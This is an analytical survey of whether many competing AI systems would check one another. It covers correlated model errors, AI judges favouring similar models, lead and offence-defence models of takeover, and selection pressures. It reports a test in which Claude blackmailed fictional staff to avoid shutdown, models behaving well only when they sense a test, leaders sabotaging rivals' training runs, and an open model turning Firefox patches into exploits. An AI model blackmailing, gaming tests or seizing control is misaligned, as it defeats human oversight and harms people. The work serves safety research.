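These figures probably exaggerate how many blind spots the models share. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would pick the same ones more often than chance. Some of the official answers are also wrong, and accurate models that agree on the right answer then count as making the same mistake. This could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy, because faulty questions account for a larger share of a better model's "errors".

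Even a moderate overlap in errors makes agreement between models less reassuring. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four possible answers. If their errors were independent, they would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one about 1.3% of the time, so only 2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. Suppose instead that whenever one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that they then choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would agree on the right answer 70% of the time and on a wrong one 6% of the time. They would agree more often, but about 8% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong.

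Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some may have been unsuitable for the job, but the gap shows that being able to apply elsewhere gives applicants little protection when the firms' models rank them similarly.

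Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what this means for AI systems that supervise one another. They designed a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement that accurate models would reach by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer another 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a score of 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

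Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger among models that developers had trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the training methods contribute to it. Using a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid the trend. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to keep distillation from distorting the results, but this would not remove the effect of one company distilling another's models.

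The researchers also had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, and this remained true after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. A judge is unlikely to mark an answer wrong if it would have made the same mistake. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta to be right 67% of the time, even though the small Qwen model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% versus 51%).

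Shared flaws are a problem for debate and other proposals in which AI systems criticise one another's work. Opposed rewards give a system a reason to point out another's mistakes, but cannot help it see a mistake it would have made itself.

Neither study tested the models of 2026, which are far more capable. If the trend has continued, their mistakes would be even more alike, but these results alone cannot show whether it has. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from the work that agents now do, such as writing a large program over several days, which can go wrong in many more ways.

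### When models misbehave in the same way

Shared misconduct is more worrying than shared mistakes. On 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the three people who proposed AI safety via debate, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI (Kahn, 2026). He considers the hope that many AI systems could keep one another in check, as people do, but objects that people vary enormously, whereas AI systems share training and alignment techniques that "may fail in a correlated way". He adds that all systems might even derive from a very small number of base models, because training is so expensive. He also notes that the balance of power between people does not always work, since some historical figures have come close to taking over the world.

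This directly answers Altman's comparison with a crowd in which most people are good. One person's cruelty is little evidence that the next person is cruel, because they had different parents, teachers and lives. But if one company's AI model turned out to be dangerous because of a training method that other companies also use, their models would be suspect too.

Amodei's evidence comes partly from an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude that it was about to be shut down. Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Amodei writes that leading models from all the other major developers often did the same when Anthropic tested them. He suggests that one source of such behaviour may be the many science fiction stories that models learn from in which AI systems rebel against people.

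Critics say that such experiments push a model into behaving badly. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar, unnoticed traps. Whoever is right, the result counts against the idea that competing companies will produce AI systems with different flaws. But the models did not misbehave every time, and Anthropic tested them separately, so the experiment does not show whether a second model would have helped with the blackmail or reported it.

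A shared flaw would also be harder to discover if models hid it in the same way. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe that nobody was testing it. If models from several companies learned to behave well only during tests, each company could truthfully report that its model had passed.

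Dung and Mai examined whether the techniques developers use to make models safe would fail in the same circumstances. They checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Two of the techniques train a model on ratings of its answers, from either people or another AI system. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that are associated with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken those patterns. The table shows their verdicts on these three techniques and on debate.

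| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept much extra cost | Works | Works | Unclear | Works |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Works |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | May fail | May fail | Works | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Works | May fail | May fail | Works |
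| Training on one kind of bad behaviour spreads to others | May fail | May fail | May fail | Works |
| Checking an answer is no easier than producing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Works |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Another technique, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, is judged to have the same weaknesses as AI feedback. The cheap techniques that fit easily into current training therefore share almost all their weaknesses. Five companies that each relied on them would have closer to one layer of protection than five.

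Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last condition in the table might make both fail. Dung and Mai recommend more research on whether developers can combine them. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it is based on their own judgement, not experiments. They also don't say how likely each condition is, and a single very likely condition could matter more than all the others.

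### Choosing systems that fail differently

People who hope that AI systems will check one another can reply that the systems don't have to be this similar. The generator that survived at Fukushima was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground than most of the others. Operators used it to keep two of the six reactors cool. Zou and colleagues' strings of odd characters, which worked well on GPT-3.5, succeeded in only about 2% of attempts against Claude 2. Even if most systems share a flaw, one may lack it, and that one may be enough to check the others.

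A system that lacks a flaw the others share helps only if someone acts on its objections. If four AI reviewers approve a bridge and the fifth finds a fault, a majority vote approves the bridge. Voting works well when errors are independent, but systems that share a flaw can outvote the one that doesn't. Having a person investigate whenever any reviewer objects would be safer, but it would take more time. If five independent reviewers each raised a false alarm on 5% of sound plans, 23% of sound plans would be investigated needlessly.

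Diversity can also reduce quality. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms as a group hired the best applicants when they all used the latest models. Those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. An employer has little reason to use a worse model to benefit the whole market, and the same is probably true of a company choosing an AI agent. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop safety techniques that are too costly for private laboratories, such as Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own.

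Diversity among systems can even increase the danger. Suppose that each of five different systems has an independent 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. The chance that all five are is one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is equals 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Then suppose that all five companies adopt the same improved safety method, which halves the risk for each system but makes them all succeed or fail together. The chance that at least one is dangerous falls to 5%, and the chance that all five are rises to 5%. The five different systems are much safer if one sound system is enough to protect everyone, but the five similar ones are safer if one dangerous system is enough to cause a disaster. Diversity is therefore most useful among systems that only check work, where a bad reviewer can do limited harm and a good one can prevent a great deal.

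Buyers can measure whether AI models make different mistakes, which is the kind of diversity that matters. Suppose a hospital plants 200 faults in sample treatment plans and asks two models to find them, and each model misses 20. If their failures were independent, both would be expected to miss the same fault only about twice. If they both missed the same 12, the second model would catch only 8 of the first one's 20 misses, instead of about 18. Such a test is more informative than the makers' names, which were also a poor guide in Lee's work to whether pricing agents would collude. Kim and colleagues point out that organisations that rank models already have the data to publish such comparisons for general knowledge, because they ask many models the same questions.

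When the test finds a large overlap, the remedy is to change whatever the models have in common. Different training data would help with factual errors, and different safety techniques with misconduct. If the advisers share a commercial bias, a buyer would need one with a different sponsor, since the convex hull condition fails when every adviser is biased in the same direction. None of this would reveal flaws that no tester had thought to plant. The best protection against those flaws is probably a check that has little in common with a language model, such as an ordinary program that calculates the load on the bridge, or an engineer who inspects it.

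## Whether the many could stop one: leads, attack and defence

Suppose five companies each build a very capable AI system, and each system has a 20% chance of being misaligned. Shared training methods make it doubtful that these chances are independent, but if they are, the chance that at least one system is misaligned is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The chance that most of them (three or more) are misaligned is only 6%. Adding systems widens the gap between these two chances.

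| Number of systems | At least one is misaligned | Most are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.6% |

Ten systems are much safer than one if sound systems can reliably stop a misaligned one, and in that case the right-hand column applies. If one misaligned system can do irreparable harm before the others stop it, the middle column applies, and every new developer makes a disaster more likely.

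The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards having many AI systems rather than a single dominant one. They imagine that only one system in ten is aligned. A single dominant system would have a 10% chance of being on humanity's side, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be. People might survive as members of a coalition, much as small states keep some influence through alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between AI systems could kill people as bystanders, and that this could reverse their conclusion.

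An aligned tenth helps people only if the strongest system cannot defeat it. That depends on the strongest system's lead, measured in time, over its nearest rival, and on how hard attack is compared with defence.

### What a few months' lead is worth

If capability doubles every T months, a system that is L months ahead is 2^(L/T) times as capable as its nearest rival. With a lead of three months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leader is 1.8 times as capable. If capability doubled every half month, the same lead would make it 64 times as capable.

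A company with a three-month lead could go from being 1.8 times as capable as its rival to 64 times as capable within three months. Suppose every system doubles its capability every 3.6 months until it can do AI research by itself, and every half month after that. When the leader reaches this point, it is 1.8 times as capable as a rival three months behind. By the time the rival gets there, the leader has doubled six more times and is 64 times as capable. Two companies that look evenly matched today could therefore be very unequal three months after one of them automates its research.

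This requires the doubling time to stay short. If improvements get harder to find, so that each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, the leader's advantage would peak at a factor of about 10 and fall to about 1.4 over the following year. Training time could also slow the leader. If every improvement needed a new model that took three months to train, a three-month lead would be worth one extra round of improvement. A system that could also improve the software around the model, or learn as it worked, would not have to wait for training.

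The leader would also have to use its capability to gain control before its rivals caught up. Winning elections or cornering a market takes years, but breaking into a rival's computers and sabotaging its next training run might take days. The security of AI companies therefore matters more here than their market share.

A model of battles that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War can help estimate how large an advantage one AI system would need against several. In the model, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Suppose five AI systems run on equal amounts of computing power and one attacks the other four. To beat them together, it must be more than 4², or 16, times as effective as each of them. If it can fight them one at a time, it only needs to be more than four times as effective, because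 each fight reduces its strength by the strength of one opponent.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-month lead | Beats four rivals one at a time? | Beats four rivals together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | No, only one of them | No |
| 1 month | 8 | Yes | No |
| Half a month | 64 | Yes | Yes |

Nobody knows whether a system that is twice as capable is twice as effective in a conflict, so these figures are only illustrative. But the row for a one-month doubling time shows that the outcome can depend heavily on whether rivals act together. Napoleon defeated several coalitions whose members fought or made peace separately, and lost in 1814 to one whose members had promised to do neither. AI systems or their owners would have to form such an alliance within weeks, against an opponent that might not look dangerous yet.

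### The debate about sudden leaps

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about how far one project could pull ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself very rapidly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working, and used the inventor Douglas Engelbart as a test case. Engelbart's team used its own tools to build better ones, and in 1968 it demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought most tools need thousands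 of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community.

He then listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be smaller when competitors buy from one another, share technical standards or learn about one another's work. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output helps it improve itself. He thought this partly explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

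Events since then have partly supported both men. No laboratory has turned into UberTool, for reasons like those Hanson gave. Researchers publish and change jobs, companies distil one another's models, and most companies depend on the same few chip makers. But AI now speeds up AI research in a way that Engelbart's tools never did for computing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this at Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing.

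Outsiders cannot properly check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If that secrecy works, it also weakens one of the forces Hanson expected to keep competitors close together.

### How close the leading systems are

The leaders are almost level on public test scores. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Google's best model and another Anthropic model were tied just behind them. A month later, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI led the index.

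Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out.

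The gap also depends on the skill being tested. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cyberattacks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight model four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a gap of six to seven months for a newer open model, using a different collection of tests.

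The gap in ability that a lead of a few months creates depends on how fast ability is growing. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, a model three months behind the best would have a time horizon of about 15 hours.

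How much the lead matters depends on how long the task is. AISI's tests include a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, which is between 15 and 27. The leader would have little advantage on a two-hour attack, and both models would probably fail at a project that takes a person a year.

None of these figures measures power. They cover only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so they cannot show how a contest between two AI systems would go. Good scores also do not guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index.

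A system's power also depends on how many copies its owner can run, how much money it controls and which computers it can reach. Two equally capable models could differ a hundredfold in the computing power behind them. A small gap in test scores is therefore reassuring only if these resources are also fairly evenly divided.

### Whether AI would keep knowledge scattered

A system, or the company that owns it, could also become dominant gradually, by running businesses better than its rivals. Hayek's knowledge problem is a reason to doubt that any central planner could do this. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this reason.

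The model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example a café chain and the people who run two of its branches. Because nobody can write a contract that covers every kind of effort, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, how hard people work depends on who owns the ovens and shops. The owner is in a stronger position when they divide the profits.

Which arrangement is better depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how much more valuable effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the share, from 0 to 1, of the value of a manager's effort that the manager could still obtain without headquarters.

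In the formula for dividing the profits, a manager's partnership with headquarters has a weight of 1/6, and working alone has a weight of 1/2. If headquarters owns everything, these terms give the manager an incentive of λ/6. If the managers own their cafés, they give 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership therefore motivates the managers more if

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. It holds when the gains from coordination are large compared with what local managers could achieve alone. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 60% more valuable. If managers can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough.

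Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's assumption that local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head. An oven is then useless to headquarters without the manager, so owning it does not strengthen headquarters' incentives, and local ownership is always better. But if software can learn what the manager knows from sales records and conversations, headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the oven, and which form of ownership is better again depends on whether λ > 1 + 3α.

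Headquarters must also be able to process all this information. Suppose a chain has 100 cafés, α is 0.2, and headquarters can process information from only ten of them. According to a further result in the paper, coordination would have to make effort about 12 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership was better. If AI let headquarters process information from all 100, the threshold would fall to about 1.2.

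As early evidence, the economists cite the rise in the four largest American retailers' share of sales, from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Walmart, for example, linked its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and managers at headquarters came to decide what each store stocked. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because retailing became concentrated for many reasons, and mostly before modern AI.

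The result could weaken the argument from markets to AI safety. If AI can collect the facts that Hayek thought no planner could, his account no longer gives a reason to expect many separate decision-makers to keep outperforming one. Ordinary commercial pressure could then produce the concentration of power that competition was supposed to prevent.

The model's outcome still falls short of a singleton. Its parties choose the arrangement that gives them the largest total gain, and nobody seizes anything. The economists also note that if a headquarters can copy its expertise, a small café can have it too, which is roughly what supporters of open models hope for. Distance, rare situations and the law could also keep some decisions local. A company that grew by these means would take years to dominate an economy, and competition authorities could watch it happen.

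### When attack is easier than defence

A system with a modest lead could defeat stronger opposition if attacking took far fewer resources than defending. Researchers call this relationship between attack and defence the offence-defence balance.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein combine it with the lead in a simple model. The leader needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable a rival. The rival needs some time to prepare a defence, but starts later because it is behind. The leader wins if

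attack time < lead + defence time

Suppose an attack takes four months to prepare, a defence takes two, and the leader is three months ahead. The rival's defence will be ready after five months, one month too late, even though it takes half as long to prepare as the attack. With a lead of one month, the defence would be ready after three months, in time to stop the attack.

More rivals make an attack less attractive, because the leader has to beat every one of them. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of beating any single rival, and values total control at 1, failure at 0 and peaceful coexistence at 0.7. Against one rival it would attack, since 0.9 is more than 0.7. Against four, if the contests were independent, its chance of beating them all would be 0.9⁴, or 66%, so it would do better to leave them alone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a system that does not know whether it is in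 the lead has more reason to defend, because another system may be about to attack it.

This is a good argument that several AI systems might coexist, but a weaker one that people would be safe among them, because the model counts an outcome as multipolar if more than one AI system survives, whatever happens to people. People are also easier to harm than software. They cannot be restored from a backup, and an AI system might be able to take control of a country just by threatening the few hundred people who run it.

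Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein summarise work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), who found that as both sides invest more, the balance may shift towards the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a program has 20 security flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one. The defender is safe only if both find the same flaw, which has a 5% chance. With much more time, the defender could find and fix nearly all of them, leaving the attacker few or none to use.

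The table shows the chance that an attacker finds at least one flaw the defender missed, if both sides search equally well and independently.

| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

If AI makes searching cheap enough for defenders to reach the bottom rows of the table, software could become safer than it has ever been. To get there, defenders would have to pass through the middle rows, where almost every attack succeeds. The calculation also assumes that both sides can use equally good tools. If the attacker found 99% of flaws and the defender only 50%, an attack would be almost certain to succeed.

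Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install a fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which researchers gave an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, security fixes for the Firefox web browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

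In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, the attack time shrank while the defence time still included the wait for an update. Developers could respond by releasing each update when they publish the fix. Hospitals, factories and water companies may find it harder to shorten the wait, since they often run equipment for decades and cannot restart it whenever a new flaw appears.

Biological attacks are probably the worst case for defenders. Researchers designed one of the Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing and authorization took until December. A pathogen could spread around the world in far less time. A hundred friendly AI systems would help little if they all had to wait for the same clinical trials.

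### Whether defenders can prepare first

Drexler's plan to have weaker AI systems build defences in advance fits Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model if the defenders start work some months before the attacker appears. The attack then succeeds only if

attack time + head start < defence time

Defenders would have seven months, counting the six that Yudkowsky allowed before stronger systems arrive and one more for such a system to prepare its attack. That would be plenty of time to update every web browser, but probably not to replace the control systems of every power station. Preparation therefore helps defenders most where they already know what needs protecting and can change it quickly.

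A lead can help the defenders if they hold it. AISI points out that the gap between closed and open-weight models gives organisations with access to the best closed systems time to strengthen their defences before anyone can download similarly capable models without the safeguards. Drexler's approach has a good chance of working against a criminal who uses an open model that is four to seven months behind.

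Yudkowsky worried about the opposite case, in which the most capable system is the attacker. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, raises a similar concern on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She expects people to rely increasingly on AI for protection, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. But if a fast feedback loop in AI research turned one company's lead of a few months into a very large gap in ability, all other AI systems might be useless against its model. In that case, she writes, "we might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude."

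To prevent this, Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model that they use internally. Other companies and the government would then have the same abilities as the leader. This would help most if a company misused a model that did what people told it. If the model were misaligned, its customers would be relying on copies of the same misaligned model to defend themselves.

Cotra's argument is strongest against defences that require outthinking the attacker during an attack, such as an AI guard that has to recognise a trick nobody has tried before. Other defences depend less on who is cleverer. A mathematical proof that a program never reads outside its own memory remains true however intelligent the attacker is, and a machine with no network connection cannot receive a message over the internet. Weaker systems could help build many such defences in advance, since a computer can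 check a proof no matter who wrote it.

Even these have limits, because a proof covers only the properties someone thought to state. A program that handles memory perfectly may still obey a forged instruction from a stolen account, and an engineer may connect a cable that was meant to stay disconnected.

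## What competition rewards and what rules it needs

Competition could harm people even if no AI system ever gets far enough ahead to overpower the others and none of them collude, because it rewards whatever sells or spreads. Cigarettes, for example, sold well for decades. Since software can help make more software, an AI system that is slightly better at getting itself copied could also gradually replace systems that serve people better.

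### Machines that make machines

The economists Ely and Szentes (2024) model this process in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. Firms own machines, and the software in each machine decides what the machine makes. A machine first makes a fixed number of new machines that run the same software, then uses its remaining capacity to make consumer goods. Machines wear out after one round. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug any of them, but the total supply of electricity is fixed.

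Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that gets e units makes 4e/(1 + e) goods a round, counting both copies of itself and consumer goods (these figures are invented). People do best with 100 machines that get one unit each. Every machine then makes one replacement for itself and one consumer good, so people get 100 consumer goods a round. Now suppose a copying error creates a few machines that each make 1.1 copies of themselves and only 0.9 consumer goods.

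The market can get rid of this strain if buyers can read the software perfectly and pay nothing for the faulty copies. Electricity costs one consumer good per unit, so a firm that runs a faulty machine spends 1 to earn 0.9, and no other amount of electricity would let it break even. The firm unplugs the machine and the strain dies out. If buyers paid full price for the faulty copies despite seeing the fault, the strain would spread.

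If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, all machines sell for the same price and get the same electricity. The faulty strain grows by 10% a round, or more than tenfold in 25 rounds, while ordinary machines only replace themselves. Strains that copy themselves even faster can then overtake it. Ely and Szentes prove that only one outcome is stable. In the example, that outcome has 300 machines, each with a third of a unit of electricity, just enough to make one replacement. The economy now makes 300 goods a round instead of 200, and people get none of them.

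Real buyers have some information, so Ely and Szentes also let them measure, with some error, how many copies a machine has made. They prove that this leads to the same disastrous outcome unless the error is exactly zero. Suppose a measurement can be off by up to 0.2 in either direction, with larger errors steadily rarer. An ordinary machine can never score above 1.2, so buyers scrap the copies of any machine that does.

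| Copies a faulty machine makes | Chance that buyers catch it | Growth of the strain per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 12.5% | −3.8% |
| 1.05 | 3.1% | +1.7% |
| 1.01 | 0.1% | +0.9% |

Halving the fault cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so a small enough fault always gets through.

The theorem describes what happens eventually, but speed matters too. In this example the fastest strain grows by about 2% a round, so it takes about 120 rounds to multiply tenfold. If the measurements were ten times more precise, it would take about 11,500 rounds. The proof also assumes that errors close to the largest possible size are very rare. If every error up to 0.2 were equally likely, buyers would have a 2.5% chance of catching a machine that made 1.01 copies, and its strain would shrink. Nobody in the model can rewrite the software, whereas a real developer who found such a fault could retrain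 the system. Still, the model shows that prices protect people only as far as buyers know what they are buying.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks of the non-profit Center for AI Safety makes a broader argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He points out that natural selection can happen without DNA, as long as individuals vary, their successors resemble them, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies adapt models to different jobs, build new models on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

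Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must never get caught. Suppose a shortcut saves a company $10,000 but carries a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine. The law-abiding agent gives up the saving. An agent that weighs the fine against the profit takes the shortcut and gains $5,000 on average. If its owner grows faster, competitors will copy its instructions. With a $300,000 fine, the shortcut would lose $5,000 on average, so the law partly determines which agents selection favours.

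Other traits could spread in the same way. An assistant built into a company's payroll system will probably outlast one that is easy to remove. An assistant that tells its owner what the owner wants to hear may also outlast an honest one.

People often cooperate because they expect something in return, but Hendrycks doubts that this motive would protect us from AI systems for long. An AI system might trade favours with people while they had something to offer. Once it was far more capable, it might treat us as we treat ravens, with which we rarely cooperate. He also thinks it would be foolish to bet that more intelligent systems will be more moral, because that would require moral truths that reason can discover, that are good for humans, and that AI systems choose to act on.

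Hendrycks's historical evidence is weaker. He notes that early AI programs such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that engineers could inspect, and that competition led developers to replace them with systems that perform better but are harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they will accept systems that work against their owners, which no company wants.

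### When buyers can tell

People do much of the selecting among AI systems, so selection may favour systems that treat them well. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the friendly ones, and AI companies that sell rude or useless assistants lose customers. But buyers select only for what they notice and care about. Many dog buyers liked flat faces, so breeders produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

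Some services, such as advice on a pension, are hard to judge even years later. Economists call them credence goods.

When buyers cannot judge quality, better products can disappear. Suppose a carefully tested agent costs $12 a task to run and is worth $15 to a customer, while a careless one costs $8 and is worth $8.50. If customers cannot tell them apart and half the agents are careful, a task is worth $11.75 on average, so no customer will pay the $12 that a careful agent costs, and only the careless agents stay on the market.

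Some customers want an agent that treats other people badly, so good information would not solve everything. In Andon Labs' vending machine contest, the model that broke a price agreement within moments of making it also finished first. A shop owner who knew this might choose that model on purpose.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which competition produces cooperation. The same parties must deal with each other repeatedly, recognise each other, and be able to build reputations and punish cheats, all before the damage accumulates. A village shopkeeper meets these conditions, but AI agents often don't, because they may deal with strangers through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or run them through shell companies. The paper mentions a study in which competition between groups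 made AI agents more cooperative, but those agents met identifiable partners repeatedly under fixed rules.

Buyers are therefore most likely to reward good behaviour when they can quickly see the results, bear any harm themselves and can easily switch. A coding assistant that breaks its owner's software meets all three conditions. A system that behaves well until it has the chance to misbehave does not meet the first.

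### Economies and states that no longer need people

Buyers also need money, and most people get theirs from work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of national income. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they do not need their taxes.

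If AI systems did most of the work, this dependence would fade even if nobody planned it and every system did exactly as its owner asked. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to a faster competitor, and a country that relied on human soldiers would fall behind one that did not.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers earn 60 of it. If AI raises output to 600 and the workers' share falls to 10%, they still earn 60 and are no poorer, but their spending now directs a tenth of the economy instead of most of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the owners of data centres then bid up the price of land and energy, the same 60 might no longer pay for rent and heating. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment.

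People own companies as well as work for them, so shareholders could keep much of the influence that workers lost. That would leave some people in charge, though perhaps very few. Kulveit and colleagues add that the shareholders might hand more and more decisions to AI systems that act too fast for them to check.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi hoped that people could keep markets, bureaucracies and democracy in check by setting them against one another. Kulveit and colleagues answer that these institutions can also corrupt one another, as tobacco companies did when they used their profits to influence politicians and the public. Fixing a problem in one institution can also create a problem in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their living, but the government would need very little from them.

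*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for a fifth of the work, those people would keep some bargaining power. So far, though, progress has sped up, as METR found at Anthropic. A better reason for hope is that voters can still act, for example by giving every citizen shares in AI companies before wages collapse. This would be much easier to pass while governments still need their citizens.

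### Agents that serve their own users and fail the group

Agents can also harm a group while serving each of its members faithfully. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine four agents arranging medical aid after an earthquake. One works for a charity, two for governments that put their own citizens first, and one for a delivery company that wants to cut costs. All four could do their jobs well and still leave the people in greatest need waiting for aid.

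Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested the problem in four simulated settings where users had to share something scarce. In one arrangement a single agent served everybody. In the other, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could send one another messages. The settings were:

- researchers who share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs;
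- programmers who each want a correction included in a software release, with too little time to test them all;
- urgent patients who need appointments at a fully booked clinic;
- friends who share a food order, restaurant booking or trip.

The table gives results for two Claude models. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic row shows how often the agents both booked an urgent patient in time and rescheduled the patient who had to move.

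| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
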